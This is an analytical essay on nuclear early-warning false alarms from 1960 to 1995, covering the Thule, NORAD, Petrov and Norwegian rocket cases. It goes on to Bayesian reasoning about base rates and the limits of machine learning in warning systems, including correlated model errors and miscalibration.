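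The table compares five alarms from three countries. Accounts of the Soviet and Russian cases come mainly from interviews and press reports, and are less certain than accounts of the American ones.

| Alarm | What the system showed | Cause | How long the doubt lasted | What people checked | How far forces went |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thule radar, October 1960 | Dozens of missiles | Echoes from the rising moon | Short, but no agreed figure | Whether an attack made political sense | NORAD at maximum alert, by one account |
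| NORAD test data, November 1979 | About 1,400 missiles | Simulated attack on live displays | Six to eight minutes | Satellites and radars | Fighters and the president's command aircraft took off |
| Failed chip, June 1980 | Two missiles, then 200, then 2,020 | Faulty part in a communications computer | Two to three minutes in the command posts | Satellites and radars, and whether the numbers made sense | Bomber crews started engines; a Pacific command aircraft took off |
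| Soviet satellites, September 1983 | Five missiles | Sunlight reflected off clouds | Minutes to judge, about 23 to be sure | The size of the attack, then other sensors | No known change |
| Norwegian rocket, January 1995 | One missile, perhaps from a submarine | Research rocket | About eight minutes | The rocket's path | President's nuclear briefcase activated |

### The moon over Norway, 1960

On 5 October 1960 a new American radar at Thule, in Greenland, reported dozens of Soviet missiles heading for North America. It had detected the moon rising over Norway. A radar judges distance by how long an echo takes to return, and an echo from the moon takes about two and a half seconds, far longer than an echo from any missile. The computer apparently matched these late echoes to more recent pulses, and so placed the source much closer.

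Officers soon recognised the mistake, though accounts differ on how many minutes it took them. In the version usually told, Air Marshal Roy Slemon, NORAD's Canadian deputy commander, asked where the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was. Khrushchev was at the United Nations in New York, and a surprise attack on the country he was visiting made little sense. This was Slemon's best evidence, because the United States had no infrared warning satellites in service yet and so could not use dual phenomenology (confirmation by two kinds of sensor).

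Accounts differ on how far the alarm went. Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip*, relying on the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American campaign group, says NORAD went to its maximum alert level. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), which draws on a once top-secret official history, mentions only a report of attack that people quickly understood to be false.

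### A simulated attack on live screens, 1979

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, Strategic Air Command (SAC) and the Pentagon showed some 1,400 Soviet missiles approaching. NORAD was testing software that simulated a Soviet attack, and the simulation somehow passed into the live warning display. After four months of tests, NORAD's commander wrote that his staff could not reproduce the failure and that he did not know whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* repeats the popular explanation that a technician loaded a training tape by mistake, which the National Security Archive calls a distortion.

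Accounts also differ on how long it took to rule out an attack. The State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the U.S. Mission* to NATO assured the allies that all commands had identified the data as false in less than six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* says the test data ran for three minutes and NORAD took eight to conclude that no attack was under way. They could both be right if the officers were privately sure before NORAD made its formal assessment. On Blair's timeline, eight minutes would be just soon enough to spare a president the briefing on an attack by land-based missiles, but too late for the kind of submarine attack that Odom thought he was facing a month earlier.

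The screens gave the crew little help because the simulation was designed to look like a real attack. According to an official report held by the National Security Archive, NORAD's staff could not immediately identify the indications as spurious. They had to check the satellites and radars, which were detecting nothing. NORAD officers later told Senator Hart that they had thought a false alarm very probable almost from the start, but their account fits poorly with the report and may reflect hindsight.

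Ten fighters took off, and so did the president's emergency command aircraft, without the president. Accounts of the missile crews' alert level range from a "low level alert" (Gulf News, citing the New York Times) to the highest alert (the Union of Concerned Scientists). Five days later the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, sent Carter a secret message calling the incident "fraught with a tremendous danger". Carter's officials replied that the message was inaccurate and unacceptable. It isn't clear whether Soviet intelligence noticed the American precautions as they happened or Soviet officials read about them in the newspapers.

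### Twos in place of zeros, 1980

At about 2:26 on the morning of 3 June 1980, a display at Strategic Air Command (SAC) showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. The count soon jumped to 200. Six minutes after the first display, another 2,020 missiles appeared, this time ICBMs, according to the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memorandum from Defense Secretary Harold Brown to President Carter. The Pentagon's screens showed nothing for 12 minutes, then 200 missiles, and then 220 ICBMs that had supposedly already landed.

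The false warning came from a message that NORAD continually sent to check that its lines to the other command posts were open. The message had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A 46-cent chip in a communications computer failed and began randomly replacing some of the zeros with twos. NORAD's own screens received their data by another route and stayed normal, so nobody there could see the false numbers it was sending to the other posts.

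In *False Missile Alerts*, Brown (1980) told Carter that staff in the command centres had recognised the data as false within two to three minutes. Hart and Goldwater give three reasons: the satellites and radars had detected no missiles, the numbers did not fit any pattern an attack would produce, and different command posts were seeing different numbers. SAC and the Pentagon could check whether the sensors had detected missiles because they received some satellite and radar data directly as well as through NORAD.

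By then, SAC had ordered bomber crews to their aircraft to start their engines, and the president's command aircraft had taxied into position. SAC gave its order in under two minutes, although NORAD had told SAC by telephone that it saw no launches. Brown explained that SAC had once kept armed bombers in the air around the clock, but now that the bombers waited on the ground, crews had to get ready at any warning, however doubtful.

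The Pentagon's duty officer then convened a threat assessment conference, which normally means an alarm is becoming more serious. According to Hart and Goldwater, he called this one to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But Pacific Command's procedures required its airborne command post to prepare for take-off whenever such a conference met. The aircraft took off after NORAD had confirmed there was no attack, and it stayed in the air for several hours. SAC's alert lasted 33 minutes, about ten times as long as its officers had needed to understand the alarm.

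Engineers changed the software to catch the fault if it recurred. On 6 June, the fault returned while NORAD was trying to reproduce it on its live system. The new software failed to catch it in time, and SAC's crews started their engines again. This alarm escalated less than the earlier one. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, lists a threat assessment conference that day. But a White House memorandum written that day, *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), puts the alarm below that level, which agrees with the senators' count of four.

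The best-known story from these years may also date from June 1980. Robert Gates, later defense secretary, wrote that Odom woke the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say 2,200. Brzezinski was about a minute from calling the president when he learned in a third call that other warning systems showed nothing. In 2012 the National Security Archive dated the incident to November 1979, but Kimball (2019), of the Arms Control Association, dates it to 3 June 1980. The June alarm began at an hour that fits, and the chip would produce numbers like 2,200, though not 250. If the later date is right, officers in the command posts had recognised the error well before Brzezinski prepared to tell the president about an all-out attack, but their conclusion reached him more slowly than the warning had.

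### Petrov's judgement, 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, the Soviet Union's new warning satellites reported a missile launch from the United States, followed by four more. The computer gave the reports its highest reliability rating. Investigators later blamed sunlight reflecting off high clouds toward one of the satellites. The alarm came less than four weeks after Soviet fighters had shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people aboard, and while Soviet intelligence was running a programme, RYaN, to look for signs of a surprise attack.

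Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer in charge at the satellite control centre, took a few minutes to decide that the alarm was false. He told the BBC in 2013 that he had put the odds of a real attack at about even and became certain only 23 minutes later, when nothing had landed. Petrov reasoned that the United States would not begin a nuclear war with only five missiles. He also distrusted a system the Soviet Union had rushed into service, and staff watching the satellite's visual images saw no missiles. Ground radars detected nothing either, but they could not have detected real missiles until several minutes after he had to report. No public evidence indicates that Soviet forces changed their readiness.

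Writers disagree about how much depended on Petrov. In *Nuclear War from a Cosmic Perspective*, Tegmark (2015) names him among the people whose heroism may have prevented a global nuclear war, and says that he decided not to pass the alarm to his superiors. But by Petrov's own account, he telephoned them and reported a malfunction. He could not have launched anything himself. In 2006 the Russian mission to the United Nations insisted that neither Russia nor the United States would ever decide to use nuclear weapons based on data from a single source or system.

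Several people probably did stand between Petrov and a launch, although Russia has an obvious interest in saying so. If he had endorsed the alarm, they would have received a warning rated at the highest reliability from the officer best placed to judge it, before any radar data was available to check it. Nobody knows how the Soviet leadership would have responded. Petrov seems to have removed a serious danger early, but there is less evidence that he alone prevented a war.

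### The Norwegian rocket, 1995

On 25 January 1995 a Russian radar detected a rocket climbing off the coast of Norway. To the radar crew, it looked like a missile fired from an American submarine. Even a single missile could plausibly begin a larger attack, because a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere might blind Russian radars. The rocket was in fact a research rocket carrying instruments to study the northern lights. Norway had told Russia about the planned launch weeks in advance, but the notice never reached the radar crew.

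In a 1997 article in *Scientific American*, Bruce Blair, Harold Feiveson and Frank von Hippel wrote that the uncertainty lasted about eight minutes, ending a few minutes before the deadline for responding to an attack. The Russians tracked the rocket until they saw it was heading out to sea. By then the alarm had reached President Boris Yeltsin, who announced the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. The device allowed him to confer and authorise a launch.

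Those three writers treat the incident as a dangerously close call. Nikolai Sokov, a former Soviet and Russian arms control negotiator, argued in *Could Norway Trigger a Nuclear War?* (1997) that the command system had worked much as it should and that others had exaggerated the danger. Opening the briefcase let Yeltsin take part in a decision, but he had to take other steps before Russia could fire. He was also fighting an unpopular war in Chechnya and had reasons to look like a president in control of his forces. Still, this is the only one of the five alarms known to have reached the person who could order a launch. Yeltsin went further into the process than any American president did in 1979 or 1980, even if he was never close to firing.

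### What each check could catch

In three of the five false warnings, a sensor detected something real (the moon in 1960, sunlight in 1983, a rocket in 1995) and a computer or crew misread it. In 1979 and 1980 the sensors worked correctly, but NORAD's computers reported attacks that no sensor had detected. The Space Force wants machine learning to improve missile recognition, which might have helped with the three misreadings but not with the errors of 1979 and 1980.

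Separate sensor data worked very well against the second kind of false warning, because officers could compare the computers' message with satellite and radar data. It was less useful when sensor readings were misread. The United States had only one type of sensor in 1960, and in 1983 the Soviet radars could confirm Petrov's judgement only after he had made it. In both cases an officer relied first on his idea of how a real attack would begin. In 1995 the radar that had raised the alarm showed a few minutes later that it was false.

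Procedure mattered more than the stories about individuals suggest. Officers checked the sensors in 1979 because their procedures required it. But on 3 June 1980, procedures also kept bomber engines running and sent an aircraft into the air after everyone involved knew the warning was false.

Officers needed six to eight minutes to recognize the 1979 warning as false, because the simulation behind it looked like a real attack, but only two or three minutes in June 1980, when the false data looked absurd. AI systems that combine many inputs into a consistent picture could make errors more like the one in 1979, because they may remove the kind of contradictions that showed officers the 1980 alarm was false.

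All of these checks needed time, and launch on warning reduces the time available. According to the National Security Archive, Odom objected in the autumn of 1979 to a plan for launching missiles under attack, arguing that warning systems were "just not good enough". He also pointed out that the missiles would strike empty Soviet silos. Blair later argued that once American war plans included such an option, it weakened the older safeguard of waiting until an attack was confirmed or had landed.

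### Can safeguards cause accidents?

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Stanford political scientist Scott Sagan argued that adding safeguards, the usual remedy for accidents, can cause new accidents. He built on Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", which holds that serious accidents are bound to happen eventually in systems whose parts interact in ways nobody can fully foresee and where events follow one another too quickly for people to step in. Each added safeguard is another part that can fail or interact with the rest. It can also hide faults, because the system keeps working when one part breaks, and people may take more risks or check less carefully if they believe something else will catch an error.

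One of Sagan's examples is the radar at Thule. SAC worried that if the radar went silent, nobody would know whether the Soviet Union had destroyed it or the communications line had failed. From the early 1960s, SAC therefore kept a nuclear-armed bomber circling nearby to check on the radar. In January 1968, one of these bombers caught fire and crashed on the ice a few miles from the base. Its hydrogen bombs did not produce a nuclear explosion. If the aircraft had hit the radar and a bomb had gone off, commanders would have lost contact with the radar and the bomber at the same time and received a report of a nuclear explosion. Because an attack would have produced the same signs, the flights meant to prevent a misunderstanding could have led commanders to mistake an accident for an attack.

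Sagan also uncovered false alarms from the Cuban missile crisis. In October 1962 the United States hurriedly turned a space-tracking radar in New Jersey towards Cuba to close a gap in its warning coverage. On 28 October the operators reported a missile that would hit near Tampa, Florida, within minutes. A satellite had come over the horizon while the radar was running a test tape that simulated an attack from Cuba. NORAD learned that the warning was false only when the expected time of impact passed and nothing exploded. No second sensor, procedure or insight had stopped the alarm before then.

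The alarms of 1979 and 1980 fit Sagan's argument closely. In 1979 NORAD was testing software, which normally makes a system safer, and the test produced the false attack. The officers had seen the danger and asked for a separate computer to test on, but their superiors refused for lack of funds. The Air Force afterwards built a separate site, which cost $16 million according to GAO. In 1980 the false data travelled in a message meant to make sure that warnings could get through.

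Officials responded that the safeguards had worked. Hart and Goldwater wrote that the United States was in no way close to nuclear war, and that the system as a whole had worked because people caught the electronic errors. They thought the bomber crews were right to start their engines, because crews who wait for certainty may not escape a real attack, and many more decisions were needed before anyone could send them to attack. Brown told Carter that there was "no chance" of anyone taking an irretrievable step on ambiguous computer data. More recently, Huessy's *Reviewing a 1980 SASC Report* used the senators' findings to rebut the claim that these alarms nearly led to war. Huessy is defending America's land-based missiles, which critics want to retire partly because of the risk of false alarms, but that doesn't change what the senators found.

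Brown was less confident in private. A week before he offered that assurance, he had written to Carter that the alarms further weakened his confidence in the computers and that the situation was "very serious". GAO considered that the false messages had nearly caused an international crisis. That is a weaker claim than saying they nearly caused a war, and Brezhnev's message makes it believable. Journalists asked the Pentagon whether Soviet officers might see American forces preparing and react in turn. Phua describes this danger, in which one side's precautions look like preparations to the other. An unnamed official answered that he hoped the Soviet Union had safeguards as good as America's.

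Sagan strongly criticises organisations for learning too little from such events. They blame a cheap chip or a careless technician, correct that fault, and conclude that the system is safe. In March 1980 NORAD's commander assured the Air Force that stringent safeguards would prevent a repeat of the November alarm. Within three months a different part had failed three times. NORAD then made deeper changes. It redesigned the line-check message so that it no longer resembled an attack warning, and installed a display of what it was sending to others. SAC told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's data with the sensors' data before alerting the bombers. In 1985 GAO reported that NORAD had addressed the known causes but that "the false events have not stopped".

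The two sides are partly talking about different safeguards. The safeguards that caught the errors were separate from the parts that failed. Satellite and radar data reached SAC without passing through NORAD's faulty computer, and officers in different places could compare what they saw. The safeguards that caused trouble shared a computer or a message format with the live system. Sagan is persuasive about these, but he does not show that removing the separate checks would have made anyone safer. His argument implies that a new AI system counts as a safeguard only if it can fail without making the other checks fail too.

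### The value of departing from procedure

Hart and Goldwater praised the officers' judgement but worried about relying on it. They noticed an "air of confusion" in the command posts once everyone knew the data were false, and asked whether the same officers could have handled a real attack amid stray errors. They thought that a checklist helps people under great pressure, but that no one can write one for every situation.

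Nathan Orlando's 2026 article in *Survival* defends the value of people departing from procedure. Petrov is the obvious example. Tegmark argues that a computer in his place would have followed protocol, and adds that some analysts think the result might have been nuclear war. *A Stable Nuclear Future* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) points out that rule-based software can only apply the rules it has been given and often performs poorly in situations its designers did not expect.

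A computer follows its protocol, and someone could have written a better one. Engineers can easily turn Petrov's reasons into rules, such as lowering the software's confidence when an attack involves very few missiles or radar has not confirmed it, but they tend to do so after an incident. Petrov's advantage was that he could use a reason nobody had thought to write down, as Slemon did when he asked where Khrushchev was. Each new rule also has drawbacks. An attacker who learned that a warning system discounts small attacks could begin with a small attack, which is what the Russian crew feared in 1995.

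People who depart from procedure can also be wrong. The officer on Oahu who dismissed the radar report in 1941 reasoned much as Petrov did, from what he knew of the wider situation. Neither could be sure at the time, but the officer, unlike Petrov, was wrong. As Betts argued, frequent false alarms make it more likely that a real warning will be dismissed. Brown told Carter in June 1980 that he was determined to keep repeated false alarms from leading officers to ignore a real one. Marshal Shulman, a senior State Department adviser, had already complained of "complacency" about handling false alarms.

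So the case for letting people depart from procedure depends on what they would do instead. Declining to endorse an alarm leaves time for other evidence to arrive, but firing does not. A rule that gave officers wide freedom to doubt a warning but no freedom to act on it alone would keep most of what Petrov contributed. Officers could still dismiss a warning of a real attack, and that mistake would be most harmful for countries that fear losing their missiles on the ground.

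### What a record without a war can prove

People caught every known false alarm before it led to a nuclear launch, but that record is only partly reassuring. If each alarm as serious as these five had a 45 per cent chance of leading to war, people would still catch all five about one time in 20 (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). Few people believe the true chance is nearly that high, but five successes alone cannot rule it out.

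The same calculation gives a tighter limit for the larger American count. With 147 possible threats and no failures, the highest plausible failure rate is about 2 per cent per threat. If possible threats occurred as often as in 1979 and 1980, that rate would still allow two disasters a year. Most of the 147 were probably easy cases, so handling them correctly is weak evidence of how people would handle a hard one.

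The record also leaves out many errors. Before June 1980 NORAD kept no records of false information produced by its own computers and communications, though its spokesmen told the senators that such errors might occur two or three times a year. Historians know most about the alarms that frightened somebody, leaked, or came out in documents decades later. If one of these alarms had ended in a full-scale nuclear war, there might be no historians to count it. Anyone able to study the record would therefore find no such war in it, whether the risk had been small or large.

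A more useful question is how many checks remained when someone caught the error, and whether they would all have worked in a crisis. If three checks each stop nine false alarms out of ten and fail independently, one alarm in 1,000 gets past all three. If a crisis makes everyone expect an attack, so that each check stops only half, one in eight gets through. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why Sagan puts so much weight on what might have happened had the 1979 alarm coincided with a Soviet missile test or a confrontation. Hart and Goldwater were probably right that several checks remained in June 1980, but they could not test how those checks would perform when officers already believed that war was coming.

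Records that governments still hold could settle part of this. The United States declassified one memorandum on the June 1980 alarms, the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alerts* (1980), only in January 2025. The most helpful record would be a full log of false indications since 1980, showing how far each one got and which check caught it. It would greatly strengthen the officials' view if separate sensors caught nearly all of them at the first step, or Sagan's if many got past two or three checks before someone happened to notice. For 1983 and 1995, the Russian duty logs and General Staff records could show what Petrov's superiors knew and what options, if any, officers put to Yeltsin.

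Historical records cannot show how crews would treat a convincing false alarm during a severe crisis, because there are so few cases. Armed forces could learn something from exercises in which crews are not told whether the attack on their screens is real within the scenario. The exercises would vary whether crews see the separate sensor readings or only a combined picture, and whether the alarm follows hours of simulated calm or days of simulated tension. Evaluators would record how often each group caught the error and how many minutes it took.

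## How far a warning of a rare attack can be believed

A crew that has checked its equipment and found no fault still has to judge how likely it is that an alarm means an attack. The likelihood depends on both the sensor's accuracy and the base rate, which is how often attacks happen.

### One alarm on a quiet day

Bayes' rule, named after the eighteenth-century English clergyman Thomas Bayes, gives the chance of an attack once an alarm has sounded. In words, it is the chance of a true alarm divided by the chance of any alarm, true or false. If A stands for an attack and W for a warning, then

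P(A | W) = P(W | A) × P(A) ÷ (P(W | A) × P(A) + P(W | not A) × P(not A))

P(A), the prior, is the chance of an attack as estimated before the alarm. P(W | A) is the chance that the sensor warns if there is an attack, and P(W | not A) is the chance that it warns if there is none.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of attack on a given day is one in a million, and that a sensor detects 99 per cent of attacks and gives a false alarm on one day in 10,000. Over a million days, or about 2,700 years, there would be on average one attack and 100 false alarms. So although the sensor is right on almost every day, an alarm means only about a 1 per cent chance of attack.

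The same problem arises in any search for something rare. *Provocative radio transients and base rate bias* (2012) gives the example of astronomers searching a million radio signals, ten of them from extraterrestrials, with software that classifies 99.9 per cent of signals correctly. The software would find the ten but also wrongly flag about 1,000 natural signals. Engineers who build software to detect network break-ins have known about the problem since at least 2000, but Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, finds that they still have no clear idea how low a false alarm rate has to be.

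The later steps are easier to follow in odds. An alarm multiplies the odds of attack by the likelihood ratio, which is the chance of an alarm during an attack divided by the chance of one without an attack. Here the ratio is 0.99 ÷ 0.0001, or 9,900. That is very strong evidence, but the odds of attack start at one to a million, so the alarm raises them to only about one to 100. The table applies the same rule to the other cases in this section.

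| Chance of attack before any alarm | What the sensors report | Chance of attack afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 (quiet day) | One alarm | About 1% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | Alarms from two fully independent sensors | About 99% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | Alarms from two sensors with a shared fault | About 9% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | One alarm, while an independent sensor detects nothing | About 0.01% |
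| 1 in 1,000 (crisis) | One alarm | About 91% |
| 1 in 1,000 | One alarm, while an independent sensor detects nothing | About 9% |

Nobody knows the real prior. *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack* says in its abstract that such figures may be "fuzzy" because so little evidence supports them. The false alarm rate is easier to compare with history. American officers held either zero or two threat assessment conferences in each year from 1977 to 1983, according to the *Appendix and Supplement* to Barrett, Baum and Hostetler's (2013) study of accidental war between the United States and Russia. Two a year is about one every 180 days. At that rate, an alarm on a quiet day would mean about a one in 5,500 chance of attack, so the invented sensor is probably better than the real system was.

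### What a second sensor adds

An alarm from a second, fully independent sensor of the same quality multiplies the odds of attack by 9,900 again, raising the chance from about 1 per cent to about 99 per cent. This is the arithmetic behind dual phenomenology. Making the first sensor more sensitive would barely help by comparison. Even if it detected every attack instead of 99 per cent of them, an alarm from it alone would still mean about a 1 per cent chance of attack, because nearly all its alarms would be false.

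If a shared fault makes the second sensor repeat one in ten of the first's false alarms, the second alarm multiplies the odds of attack by about ten (0.99 ÷ 0.1) instead of 9,900, and the two alarms together mean about a 9 per cent chance of attack. A crew that believed the sensors were independent would be almost certain of an attack that was probably not happening. They would not discover the mistake through experience, because at these rates the two sensors would give a false alarm together only about once in 270 years.

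A sensor that detects nothing also provides evidence. If one sensor warns of an attack and an independent one detects nothing, the chance of attack falls to about one in 10,000. Officers relied on this in 1979 and 1980, when the satellites and radars showed no missiles. This reasoning works only if the second sensor would have detected a real attack by then. In 1983, the Soviet radars would not have. Silence can also be evidence of an attack. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (Blum and Paté-Cornell, 2018) applies Bayes' rule to the events before Pearl Harbor and concludes that the Japanese fleet's radio silence provided considerable information, which people at the time misread.

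Sensor fusion can hide a fault shared by several readings, or the fact that one sensor detected nothing. In the 2025 article *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, Lin argues that an AI system combining all the warning data would almost certainly have taken the simulated attack of 1979 for a real one, since a realistic simulation contains everything the sensors would report in an attack. He thinks someone would have had to look beyond the sensor data to recognise the error. But the satellites and radars themselves exposed it, so the result would have depended on where the software got its data. The software could have flagged the contradiction between the sensor data and the simulated attack if it had received data directly from the sensors. If it had received everything through NORAD's computer, it would have combined several false readings with a common cause into one confident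 answer.

Using several AI models does not guarantee that their errors will be independent either. Most of the evidence comes from language models, which are very different from missile sensors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models on one leaderboard both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with one third for random guessing. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when different companies had made them. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) tested models from three companies on forecasts of 568 events and found that their errors correlated at 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for typical human forecasters. All three models overestimated how often the events would happen.

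Taking a vote among several models may not make the answer more reliable. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority answer of 15 models was right 84.3 per cent of the time, while the best single model scored 90.5 per cent. At least one of the 15 had the right answer to 98.4 per cent of the questions, so the vote missed an available right answer on about 14 per cent of them.

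The experiment in Wang's *When Individually Calibrated Models Become Collectively Miscalibrated* (2026) is closer to sensor software. Wang trained five programs to detect network attacks and card fraud, each on a different random 60 per cent of the data's features. Their outputs still correlated at 0.96 to 0.98. Accurate programs agree when they are right, so this figure overstates how often they would fail together. It is still a reason for caution about the separate algorithms that Richter and Tom would count as a safeguard in China. If engineers trained an infrared program and a radar program on the same simulated attacks, both could learn the same errors about what an attack looks like.

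### The same alarm in a crisis

If a crisis has raised the chance of attack to one in a thousand, a single alarm from the same sensor means there is about a 91 per cent chance of a real attack. People who believe alarms more readily in a crisis are therefore reasoning correctly, provided the danger has really grown that much. If leaders only imagined the increase, they would act as if an attack were 91 per cent likely when the true figure was still 1 per cent.

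The 91 per cent figure also holds only if false alarms stay as rare as they were. They may well become more common in a crisis, because commanders bring in improvised sensors, as they did with the New Jersey radar in 1962, and adversaries start jamming. If false alarms rose to one day in 100, an alarm in the same crisis would mean only about a 9 per cent chance of attack.

NORAD used a cruder method during the Cold War. Barrett and colleagues quote Blair's account that NORAD in effect gave equal weight to infrared satellites, ground radars and strategic intelligence, and that positive signs from any two justified a high-confidence assessment. International tension and one false alarm could have met that standard. Intelligence about a crisis should count, because it changes the probability of attack before any alarm, but it has to be extremely good to count as much as a sensor reading. If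 it justified only a tenfold rise in that probability, from one in a million to one in 100,000, the probability of attack after the alarm would be about 9 per cent.

In a crisis, NORAD was prepared to treat the unexplained loss of a sensor as a sign of attack, since sabotage or jamming might have caused it. But sensors also break down for ordinary reasons, so an outage that should have made a crew less sure of what was happening could instead be taken as confirmation of an attack.

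Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986), in *Accidental Nuclear War*, used NORAD's data to estimate the danger if both superpowers adopted launch on warning. They concluded that about half of lengthy crises would produce a false alarm severe enough to trigger an attack. There have been very few lengthy crises against which to check this estimate. It also depends on how readily leaders would fire, which the alarm data don't measure.

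### Where to set the threshold

Operators make STRATCOM's trade-off between missed launches and false reports by setting a threshold, the signal strength at which a detector sounds the alarm. The trade-off can be steep. If the signals on days with and without an attack follow two bell curves of equal width, lowering the threshold to detect 99.9 per cent of attacks instead of 99 per cent would increase false alarms from one day in 10,000 to about one in 640. The chance that an alarm was real would then be about 0.06 per cent. Raising the threshold until false alarms came once in a million days would increase that chance to about 47 per cent, but the detector would miss one attack in ten instead of one in 100.

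A better sensor separates the readings produced by an attack more clearly from those produced without one, so it can reduce both false alarms and missed attacks. Changing the threshold reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other.

The right threshold depends on what each mistake costs. *Minimization of Attack Risk with Bayesian Detection Criteria* uses a likelihood ratio test for this, which combines the prior with the detection and false alarm rates. In its simplest form, the rule is to act when

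chance of attack ÷ chance of no attack > cost of acting wrongly ÷ cost of failing to act

The harm done by a false alarm or a missed attack depends on the response, so different responses need different thresholds. If starting bomber engines in a false alarm does one two-hundredth as much harm as losing the bombers on the ground, a 1 per cent chance of attack is enough to justify starting them. If firing at a country that has not attacked is as bad as failing to fire at one that has, the chance must exceed 50 per cent, and many people would demand far more. A country whose submarines would survive a first strike loses less by waiting, so it can set a higher threshold. For the same reason, Horowitz and colleagues expect countries that are less sure they could retaliate to take more risks with automation.

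In Blum and Paté-Cornell's model, an analyst can also wait for another signal. The model weighs what that signal might reveal against the time the response needs, and it counts a warning that comes too late as a missed one. Waiting for independent evidence is very valuable in the worked example, where the evidence moves the chance of attack from 1 per cent to either 99 or 0.01 per cent, but under launch on warning there may be no time to wait.

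### Why a model's confidence is hard to calibrate

The Defense Innovation Unit wants every alert to carry a confidence score. Such scores are useful only if they are calibrated, meaning that about 90 per cent of the alerts scored at 90 per cent turn out to be real. Engineers can check this for missile launches, but not for attacks. Horowitz and colleagues note that there is "zero actual data" on which signs would reliably reveal an imminent pre-emptive nuclear strike. They conclude that a learned model could at best report that some behaviour was outside the norm. Simulated attacks can supply training data, but a model trained on them learns what its designers think an attack would look like.

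Simulated examples also distort the base rate. A model learns little from an event that almost never appears in its training data, so engineers often add artificial examples of the rare event or remove ordinary ones. SMOTE is a popular method of adding them. According to a review of its use, *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026), a model trained on balanced data learns the wrong base rate and gives the rare event too high a probability. If engineers trained a model on equal numbers of days with and without a nuclear attack, it would give a score of 99.99 per cent to the alarm that really means a 1 per cent chance of attack.

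Engineers who know the true base rate can put it back into the calculation. The method in *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) assumes that each kind of event looks the same in use as it did in training, and nobody can guarantee that for a nuclear attack. The SMOTE review also describes simulations in which recalibration could not always repair the damage, and none of the 71 empirical studies it examined had measured calibration. In *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026), the damage grew with the number of artificial examples. Ordinary cases outnumbered rare ones by at most 70 to one in that paper's data, compared with a million to one in the worked example.

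Rare events can sometimes be predicted because, as *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) explains, an event can be very unlikely overall and still be likely given the right evidence. The paper describes methods for predicting when a quantity will pass a very high level, and researchers have applied these methods to solar flares. A model can learn something about large flares from small ones. It may learn much less about a first strike from a test launch, because the two differ in what a government has decided as well as in size.

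Calibration also gets worse when conditions change. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) cites earlier work in which calibration deteriorated on unfamiliar data even where accuracy partly held up. A crew could therefore see that its software still recognised missiles and not realise that the confidence scores had become unreliable. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained 420 image classifiers and tested them after changes such as a new medical scanner or a different location. Combining several models improved calibration, as did starting from a large model that others had already trained. But improving calibration for new conditions often made it worse for familiar ones. If warning software behaves the same way, making its scores more reliable in wartime could make them less reliable on quiet days,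 when crews learn how far to trust them.

An adversary may change the conditions on purpose. In 2019, Horowitz and colleagues described inputs designed to make a neural network misidentify something with high confidence, and "data poisoning", or tampering with training data so that the model learns the wrong thing. They knew of no full solution to the first problem. Their account is seven years old and concerns neural networks in general, so it does not show how easily anyone could deceive a particular warning system today. An attacker would usually want its missiles to pass for clutter, which would cause a missed warning. A third party hoping to start a war between two others would have more reason to fake an attack. Bayes' rule offers little protection against either deception, because it requires knowing how often a signal appears without an attack, and someone who can produce the signal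 at will can change that rate.

Software could partly remedy this by reporting what it measured. Horowitz and colleagues note that Petrov's screen could have displayed "flash" instead of "missile strike", though he would then have needed an extra step to interpret it. Software could likewise report a likelihood ratio and leave the prior to people. They would then be less likely to count the crisis twice, once in the software's score and again in their own judgement.

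### Cutting the common false alarms

People who favour machine learning can accept all of this and still expect the technology to reduce both false alarms and missed attacks. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) summarises their case. It is strongest for common errors such as glare, debris and false tracks, because engineers have plenty of examples with known answers. Lin considers AI poorly suited to judging intent, but thinks it less risky where people can check its output against a clear right answer.

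Northrop Grumman reportedly cut false tracks by 80 per cent. If false alarms in the worked example fell by as much, the chance that an alarm means an attack would rise from about 1 per cent to about 5 per cent. Nobody has shown that false alarms reaching commanders would fall that far.

If there were fewer false alarms, they would also coincide less often. Barrett and colleagues put the number of missile display conferences at 43 to 255 a year between 1977 and 1983, apparently leaving out the routine ones, and take three and a half minutes as the most likely average time to resolve one. If they occurred at random, a new one would begin before officers had resolved the previous one about once in 80 years at the lower rate and about once in two years at the higher. The number of coincidences is proportional to the square of the alarm rate, so removing 80 per cent of alarms would remove 96 per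 cent of coincidences. This may be the best statistical argument for the software, because a crew under pressure could easily take two unrelated errors for confirmation of an attack.

The software might not prevent rare false alarms like those of 1979 and 1980, which did not come from clutter. Crews who heard fewer false alarms overall might also be more likely to believe the rare ones that remained.

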